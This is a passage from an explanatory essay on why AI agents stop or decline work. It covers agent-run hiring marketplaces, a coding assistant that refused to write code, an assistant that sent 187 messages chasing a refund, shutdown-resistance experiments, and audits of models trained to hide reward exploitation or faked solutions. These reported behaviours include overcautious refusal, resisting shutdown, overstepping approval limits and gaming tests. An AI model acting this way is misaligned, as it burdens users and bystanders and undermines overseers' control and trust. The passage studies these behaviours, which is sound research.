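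Luna can't treat its staff's time as free, because their wages reduce the shop's profit, but wages don't reflect everything that makes a job unpleasant. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna described its success in terms of profitability and brand growth, neither of which directly includes whether the staff mind the work. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, Luna claims to have changed employees' schedules without prior human approval, though Moneywise reports that Andon Labs still approves significant purchases.

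If the claim is true, Luna could move someone to an early shift for a small gain in sales, and its objective would not account for the worker's lost sleep. The workers' main protection comes from Andon Labs. Fortune reports that the company, rather than Luna, formally employs the shop's two workers and guarantees their pay.

### Marketplaces where agents can hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post paid jobs for people without using a browser. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile only shows that someone signed up, and there are far fewer jobs.

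Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software, although a person could have used them too. The listings offered places for 12,049 workers. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many places were filled, but all of them are below 3% of the total.

A larger count followed in the summer. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined listings from 31 May, nearly all from RentAHuman, and kept 779 that offered a task. Of these, 676 were labeled "human", 72 were labeled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other", according to *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026). RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

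The labels could understate the number of agents. In February, 300 of the 303 listings in the site's data had a poster labeled human, even though about a third of the listings had come through the software channels. YeckehZaare also warns that the labels can't be verified from the public data.

People have earned money through the site, though not necessarily from an AI. Pérez Colomé describes someone in Budapest who received $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was Peter Weiler, an artist who wanted to try the site. In Porto, somebody earned €9 by walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, with no reason given in the listing.

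If agents hire people mainly because agents have no bodies, their listings should involve physical work more often than listings posted by humans. YeckehZaare found that 75.0% of the listings labelled as an agent's or bot's involved physical action, proof of location or repeated monitoring, compared with 55.3% of those labelled as a human's. But the agent listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data, so the paper presents the difference as a hypothesis.

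One account in the February data is a better candidate for an AI declining work it could have done. It posted seven software development and design jobs under the names "Cursor Agent" and "User", typically less than 90 seconds apart. A coding agent could presumably have attempted at least some of them. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that a coding assistant may have outsourced part of its work, perhaps without its user's knowledge, but they can't rule out that a person ran the account. Even if an assistant posted the jobs itself, the listings don't show whether it had already tried and failed to do the work, or whether its user had asked it to test a new website.

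An agent that hires someone for a physical job can create extra work that it doesn't pay for. Futurism's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* recounts how Reece Rogers, a reporter for *WIRED*, accepted a $110 job delivering flowers to Anthropic. When he realised that it was a marketing stunt for an AI startup, he stopped replying. The agent sent him ten follow-up messages, as often as every 30 minutes, and then wrote to his work email. The fee was for the delivery, and sending reminders took the agent almost no effort, so it had little reason to limit them.

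### A coding assistant that told its user to write the code

An AI can also pass work back to the person who assigned it. In March 2025, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, was working on skid marks for a racing game. *Coding AI refuses to write code, tells user to learn programming* reports that the assistant produced 750 to 800 lines of code and then replied, "I cannot generate code for you, as that would be completing your work". It told him to develop the logic himself, saying that generated code could make him dependent and give him fewer chances to learn.

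Tom's Hardware's *AI tool tells user to learn coding* raises the possibility that the user's trial version had a limit. That would explain why the assistant stopped writing code, but not why it then lectured the user. The assistant may have picked up the habit from human text, since experienced programmers often tell beginners to work problems out for themselves, or the company may have instructed it to encourage learning. A general aversion to writing code is less likely, given how much the assistant had already written. The account rests on one user's forum post, so it can't show how often this happened.

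The assistant's stated reason also points to a failure that subtracting points for human time wouldn't prevent. Suppose an objective subtracts 5 points for the user's effort but adds 6 for what he learns. The assistant then gains 1 point by handing the code back, before counting any effort it saves itself. If the user only wants a working game, the objective includes his interests but measures them incorrectly.

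### One refund and 187 messages

Agents can also create work for people who never agreed to take part. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) tested this with an invented passenger whose £350 train from London to Glasgow had been cancelled. She had missed the 28-day refund deadline by a week. She told her assistant to try everything possible, and said she didn't care what it took and would do nothing herself. The test ran once with each of six models. The assistants could read the live web, but a language model played everyone they wrote to, so no real official or company received a message.

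Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days. Vals AI counted 69 of them as going to officials, council members and the press: 50 to the office of the local member of parliament, 18 to councillors and 1 to the press. That count excludes 3 messages to the Department for Transport. The other 115 went to companies, ombudsmen and consumer groups. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same instruction, sent 8 messages in 12 simulated weeks.

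Grok pursued the refund energetically, so it was not declining work in the usual sense. But each message it sent would have given a real recipient something to read and perhaps answer. At five minutes each, Grok's messages would have taken nearly 16 hours of other people's time, including more than four hours in the member of parliament's office. Opus's eight messages would have taken 40 minutes.

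Putting a price on that time would have changed which messages were worth sending. At £15 an hour, five minutes is worth £1.25. An assistant that counted this cost against a £350 refund should send a message only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 0.36 percentage points. If the assistant ignores the cost, almost any chance is enough, and the user had said she didn't care what it took. In this scenario the refund was impossible, so the messages took up people's time with no benefit.

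The user's refusal to do anything herself also moved work onto others. All six assistants asked her bank to reverse the payment, but the bank required identity checks that only she could complete. The assistants kept writing anyway, sending the bank 152 messages in total, and it never opened a dispute. GPT-6 Astra also wrote 14 times to free legal clinics at two universities, where in real life the messages would have competed with those of people who had a case.

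The instruction is the most obvious cause of this behavior, and nothing in the results suggests that any assistant found the work unpleasant. But the instruction can't be the only cause, because Opus received the same one and sent about 4% as many messages as Grok. The models' training may explain the difference, but it could also be chance, because each model was run only once.

### Software that already assigns work

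Many companies already use software to direct their employees. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, such as setting schedules, allocating tasks, tracking the speed of work and penalising poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had adopted at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

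The definition is broad, and many of these tools don't use AI. The ones that don't are useful for comparison, because nobody would explain a simple scheduling program's decisions by its tastes. Suppose a firm's program has to cover every shift at the lowest wage cost. It will give someone a late shift followed by an early one if that is cheapest, because the firm left tiredness out of the objective. An AI agent with the same objective would have the same reason to do it.

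Firms sometimes include such things. The OECD's list has tools that track fatigue, health and safety, but measuring fatigue won't protect anyone unless the firm uses the measurements when it assigns work. Among managers whose firms used the tools, 27% reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, though 60% thought the software improved their own decisions.

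The survey shows that software that directs people's work is already common, so if an AI did the same, we would not need to assume that it preferred easier work. The survey can't show that these tools have made jobs worse, because it covered managers rather than the workers who receive the instructions, and it did not measure how much unpleasant work the software gave those workers.

### Whether models hand over the dull work

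Language models tend to choose shorter lists of tedious items, so they might also hand tedious work to people more often. The marketplace studies don't test this, because they record what requesters asked for but not what an agent chose to keep for itself. The refund test gave every assistant the same job, so it can't show whether a duller job would have led to more messages.

To test directly whether an agent is averse to tedious work, researchers could give it tedious and interesting tasks that it performs equally accurately and that require the same amount of computing. A tool would let the agent pass any task to a person, but each use would deduct a stated number of points from its score. The researchers would raise that deduction until the agent stopped using the tool. If doing a task itself deducts 2 points, an agent with no preference should stop handing over both kinds once the deduction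 for handing over exceeds 2. If it kept handing over alphabetical sorting at deductions of up to 6 points but stopped at 2 for metaphors, the difference of 4 would be evidence of an aversion to sorting.

The agent might also give up more points because it wrongly expects to make mistakes in the sorting, so the researchers would have to ask how accurately it expects to sort. They would also need to check that losing points affects its choices at all. In the writing competition, models did no better work for a prize they preferred, and an agent could be just as indifferent to points deducted in a prompt. A fixed budget of points would be a better test, because an agent that used them all to avoid the first few lists would have to sort the rest itself.

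## How researchers tell the explanations apart

Researchers can't tell why an agent stopped early just by watching it, because many combinations of goals and mistakes lead to the same behaviour. They can narrow down the causes by changing one part of the agent's situation at a time and comparing the result with what each explanation predicts.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose two AI agents are each assigned 10,000 invoices to check, and both stop at invoice 300. One is competent but dislikes invoices, so it checks as few as it can. The other wants to check them all but is clumsy, and mistakes the end of the first page of files for the end of the batch. Both give the office the same 300 results and the same summary.

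In statistical terms, the agents' goals are not identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine them. The problem appeared early in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since an agent with nothing to gain has no reason to choose one action over another. Watching the agent in many settings removes much of this ambiguity, but only if the agent always makes the best choice available.

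Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied agents that make mistakes. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all its skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

p(R) = π.

They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The table adapts three of their examples to the invoice agent, which stops at 300 in every case.

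| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To stop at 300 | It picks what it wants most |
| To carry on past 300 | It picks what it wants least |
| Nothing | It stops at 300 regardless |

An agent that always picks what it wants least seems absurd, and the obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help. Describing any agent in the table takes barely more words than describing the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of particular wants and weaknesses takes more. The realistic account also has an opposite of almost the same length, which reverses both the wants and the way of choosing. (The argument assumes a reasonable language for writing the descriptions, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable.)

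Armstrong and Mindermann developed their proof while studying how an AI might learn what humans want, but it applies to any agent. It holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more tests alone can't remove the ambiguity. Researchers also need an assumption about how the agent chooses, for example that it usually picks the options it values more. With AI, they can also use evidence other than behaviour, such as the training data and the grading rules.

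### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

Researchers can extend the earlier formula for choices between two tasks to include a tendency to err:

P(metaphors over invoices) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

Here d is how much more the model values writing metaphors, and β now stands for how closely its choices follow its values. If the model picks metaphors 73% of the time, d and β could both be 1, or d could be 0.1 and β could be 10. The choices determine only the product of d and β, so a strong preference followed loosely can produce the same choices as a weak preference followed closely. Yamin and colleagues therefore fixed the amount of noise in their study of medical decisions and interpreted only the ratios between costs.

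*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and errors at the same time. Three open models played three games in which a player weighs its own earnings against a partner's earnings and the environment. From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each model valued each outcome and how far its decisions departed from the ideal in each of five ways. A model might discount the future, look only one step ahead, choose imprecisely, repeat its last action or occasionally act at random.

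An agent could stop early because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose three invoices remain, the agent loses 1 point for each one it checks, and it earns 10 points for finishing the batch. An agent that plans to the end expects to gain 7 points and continues, but one that looks only one step ahead expects to lose a point and stops, even though it values a finished batch just as highly.

To check their method, Abels and colleagues told the models what to value and compared the estimates with those instructions. The two correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 across the games. Estimating preferences and errors together also gave better predictions of unseen choices than assuming perfect planning. In one game, though, models told to value only the environment had an average estimated weight of 0.42 on it, where full obedience would give 1. Either the models didn't follow the instructions or the method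 estimated their preferences incorrectly.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate an agent's preferences from how it makes decisions. The method starts from assumptions that favour near-perfect choices, and its formula excludes any agent that reliably picks what it values least. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. This one seems reasonable for a language model.

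An agent's beliefs make its goals still harder to infer. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for checking the next batch, and continues only if the chance of finding a serious error, multiplied by the value of finding it, is more than 1. An agent that puts the chance at 1% and the value at 50 expects 0.5 points and stops, and one that puts the chance at 20% and the value at 4 expects 0.8 and also stops. If the office tells both agents that the chance is 10%, the agent that values errors highly expects 5 points and goes back to work, while the other expects 0.4 and doesn't. Yamin and colleagues did something similar with diagnoses. They supplied either the correct probability of illness or a new set of costs, and checked whether decisions changed as they should if only that part had changed.

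### Changing one thing at a time

The easiest test is to ask the agent for more effort while keeping the invoices, tools and grading the same. An agent that can't do the work should stop at about the same point, while one that was doing less than it could should get further. Asking for more effort clearly improved the entries in the writing competition, so inability didn't explain the weaker versions. But the test doesn't distinguish a habit of stopping early from a dislike of invoices, since a plain request might overcome either.

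The office could instead keep the instruction but change the grading, and tell the agent that its score now depends on the whole batch, not just the invoices it has checked. If the agent stopped because stopping scored best, it should now continue. If it still stops, the old scoring rule may still be the cause, because training on that rule could have left a habit that telling the agent about the new one doesn't remove. Retraining a copy of the agent with the corrected reward would test this better.

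Researchers could change who benefits from the work, for example by giving the agent the same invoices for a hospital and then for a casino. A difference in its behavior could reflect a preference about beneficiaries or trained caution about gambling. As in the donation experiments, this test could not reveal a dislike of the task itself.

An opt-out tests that dislike more directly. The office keeps the task the same but lets the agent skip all of it without penalty. An agent that would rather do nothing than check invoices has a reason to accept, while one that misunderstood the instruction has no particular reason to. The office also needs to offer the opt-out with a different task that the agent finds equally hard, because an agent might opt out of anything it expects to fail. It should vary the wording too, since the agent could take an offer to skip the work as a hint that the office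 wants it skipped.

If a written rule caused a refusal, removing the rule should end the refusal. The office can delete "do not process medical information" from the prompt and submit invoice 301 again. It can't delete a rule the developer trained into the model, so a refusal that persists could come from the developer's policy, an overextended habit or a preference. Only someone who can train the model with and without the rule can make the full comparison, which is one reason users could not settle the November 2026 dispute about Claude.

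Developers can also compare versions of a model from different stages of training, as in the coin-toss experiment, to find when a tendency first appeared. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 models before extra training that made them misaligned, after it, and again after training to correct the misalignment. The original models' ratings of their own misalignment averaged 0.04. After training on trivia, the full-size model's self-ratings averaged 0.56 on one measure. Because the original ratings were so low, the added training is the most likely source of the misalignment.

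### Clarifying which instruction comes first

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that some models resisted shutdown while finishing a task. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), by two researchers at Google DeepMind, investigated whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or were unsure which instruction mattered more.

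In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and submit its answers. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine, which would prevent the model from submitting anything. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made that request. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied |
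|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes only after it submits its answers | 100% |

In the top row, the 93% of runs in which Gemini failed to comply include those where it tried to submit its answers early or save its results, as well as those where it sabotaged the shutdown. Palisade had used a looser measure, which counted only successful sabotage.

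Telling the model that shutdown took precedence removed the conflict between its instructions, and the resistance disappeared. The result in the bottom row is harder to reconcile with a strong survival drive, because the wording was the original one. A model that wanted to keep running would have as much reason to resist after finishing the maths as before, while a model that only wanted to finish would have no reason left. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. (Even so, a model that never fails in 500 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.)

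Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Fewer runs were non-compliant after a warning, but the reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them.

In a follow-up study, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own test, it reduced resistance less than their own wording did. They take this sensitivity to wording as evidence against a strong, robust drive for self-preservation, but accept that both sets of results are consistent with a mild preference for it. Palisade had not claimed that the models had a general will to survive, and both groups attribute much of the behaviour to a drive to finish the task.

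The remaining dispute is about how worrying it is when a model resists shutdown to finish a task. Critics commenting on the DeepMind post argue that an agent which does this to finish its maths is already showing instrumental convergence, and that an explicit order outweighed this reasoning in just one case. They doubt that developers can write prompts that anticipate every such case. One of the researchers replied that a goal the model takes from its instructions is much less dangerous than one it keeps across conversations, because the instructions can also limit how it pursues the goal.

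Clearer instructions can't easily rule out a mild preference as the reason a model declined a task, because models often follow explicit orders anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that confusion and a mild preference are equally likely at first, and that the chance of compliance after a clear order is 0.95 if the cause was confusion and 0.8 if it was a mild preference. Seeing the model comply then raises the probability of confusion only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8), or about 54%.

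Later findings on resistance to shutdown also differ. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost none when prompts didn't stress the goal, while researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect other models from shutdown without that emphasis.

The accounts office could try a similar test by telling its agent to check all 10,000 invoices before writing any summary, even if the run takes a long time. If the agent then finishes the batch, the office has solved its practical problem, although the agent might still choose other work if it had the option. If the agent stops at 300 again, unclear wording is a much less likely cause.

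### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

To separate inability from the other explanations, researchers need an estimate of what the agent could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the abilities it has for the goal in its instructions. Their measure is

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score).

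A goal-directedness of 1 means that the agent uses its full ability, and 0 means that it does no better than choosing at random. Suppose random guessing gets 50% of invoices right, and an agent gets 90% right one at a time but only 60% right in a large batch. Its goal-directedness is (60 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.25. A weaker agent that gets 70% right one at a time and 68% right in the batch has a goal-directedness of (68 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 0.9. The weaker agent uses more of its ability and, in this example, also gets more of the batch right.

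Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on tasks with simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but its height measurements were typically off by 10%. Averaging four measurements of a block would halve that error. To find out what the models could do, the researchers first had them estimate the height of a single block as a separate task. They then simulated how well a model would choose blocks if it measured just as carefully when building the tower.

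Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Having to handle longer text did not cause the drop in performance. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests a general trait.

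A low score shows that a model left some ability unused, but doesn't show why. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have taught models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A dislike of measuring would also lower the score. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but still fell well short of what it could do.

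The method also assumes that the model knows how to combine the separate skills, since otherwise poor planning would look like poor motivation. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. Their evidence comes from one simple environment and models available in early 2025. They left out models that reason at length before acting, because those often invented the environment's responses, so the scores may not hold for current agents.

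Analysing the network's internal activity could help explain a low score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to reach a target on a grid. The researchers used the network's activity to recover a rough map of the agent's position and the target, and found that the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A similar analysis of the invoice agent might show whether it had lost track of the 9,700 remaining invoices or had kept track of them and stopped anyway.

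### Testing the methods on models with a known objective

With an ordinary model, nobody can be sure whether an investigation has found the right cause. Researchers can check their methods by training a model to have a hidden objective and seeing whether investigators who don't know the objective can find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and hide that it was doing so, then gave it to four teams. Three teams found the objective.

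In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, each with two training methods, and used two further methods to train the models not to confess. An investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model. It could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

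The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the model under investigation to continue. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A method that works on one planted objective may therefore fail on another, and nobody knows which type most resembles a goal that arises by accident.

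Some of the failures are relevant to the disputes about Claude. One tool pushed a model's internal activity towards honesty, which often led the models to confess to faults they did not have. This sent the investigator after false leads and lowered its success rate to 22.3%, so a model's confession is poor evidence even when researchers have tried to make the model honest. Another tool gave the investigator summaries of earlier tests. In half the runs where it read them, the investigator went on to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. This supports the doubts about audits that set out to find sabotage in Claude's code.

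None of the 14 planted behaviours was a dislike of dull work. The closest to declining work was withholding information from users who might harm animals, which the investigator found in 60 of 64 runs through conversation alone. The investigator had more trouble with a model that faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A tool for reading the network's activity picked up signs related to programming tests, but the investigator asked general questions about code and missed the cheating.

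A good method must also avoid flagging harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three saboteurs and two harmless models. A human working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, though, so this was an easier test than *AuditBench*.

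Researchers could test methods for explaining declined work by training several invoice agents that all stop at 300 invoices. One would learn to stop from a faulty grading rule, another would learn it from short batches, and a third would have a planted preference for different tasks. If investigators could reliably match each agent to its cause, there would be more reason to trust their explanation of an agent whose cause is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that emerge more diffusely in training, so success on this test would not guarantee the same accuracy on a real system.

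### Matching the remedy to the cause

The accounts office needs to know why the AI stopped at invoice 300, mainly because each cause needs a different remedy. The table lists each explanation with a test that would help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Telling test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It could not do the work | Give it invoices 301 to 600 as a new job. If it fails again, it lacks the skill, and if it succeeds, it may have lost its place | Provide better tools or smaller batches |
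| The instruction was unclear | Say that checking all 10,000 comes before any summary, and see whether it carries on | Keep the clearer instruction |
| The objective rewarded stopping | Retrain a copy with a score that depends on the whole batch, and see whether it carries on | Rewrite the objective |
| Other work served its goal better | Take away the other work, or make invoice checking serve the same goal | Bargain, or retrain the goal |
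| A rule told it to refuse | Remove the rule, or replace the medical details with ordinary ones | Narrow the rule if it is too broad, and otherwise leave it |
| Training left a habit | Compare it with a copy trained on longer batches | Retrain it on longer and more varied jobs |
| It prefers other tasks | Offer it equally hard tasks and an opt-out, many times and in varying order | Permit opting out, bargain or retrain |

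Retraining can work when researchers can measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving the models' general ability. To reduce early stopping this way, an office would first need a measure that an agent could not satisfy just by marking invoices complete.

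If an agent is allowed to opt out, the office can see when it refuses and send the work to another model or a clerk. However, some work will come back undone, and an agent may also opt out just because it found the instruction confusing. Bargaining means offering the agent something it values in return for the work, such as time on another task. In theory, this should persuade an agent with a competing goal, but models in the writing competition did no better work for a prize they preferred, so there is little reason to expect much from bargaining with current models.

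The office can clarify the instruction or split the batch in an afternoon, but it needs the developer's help to compare differently trained copies, so it makes sense to start with the two quicker tests. It should run them separately, because if it does both at once and the agent then finishes, it won't know whether the agent had misunderstood the job or lost its place.
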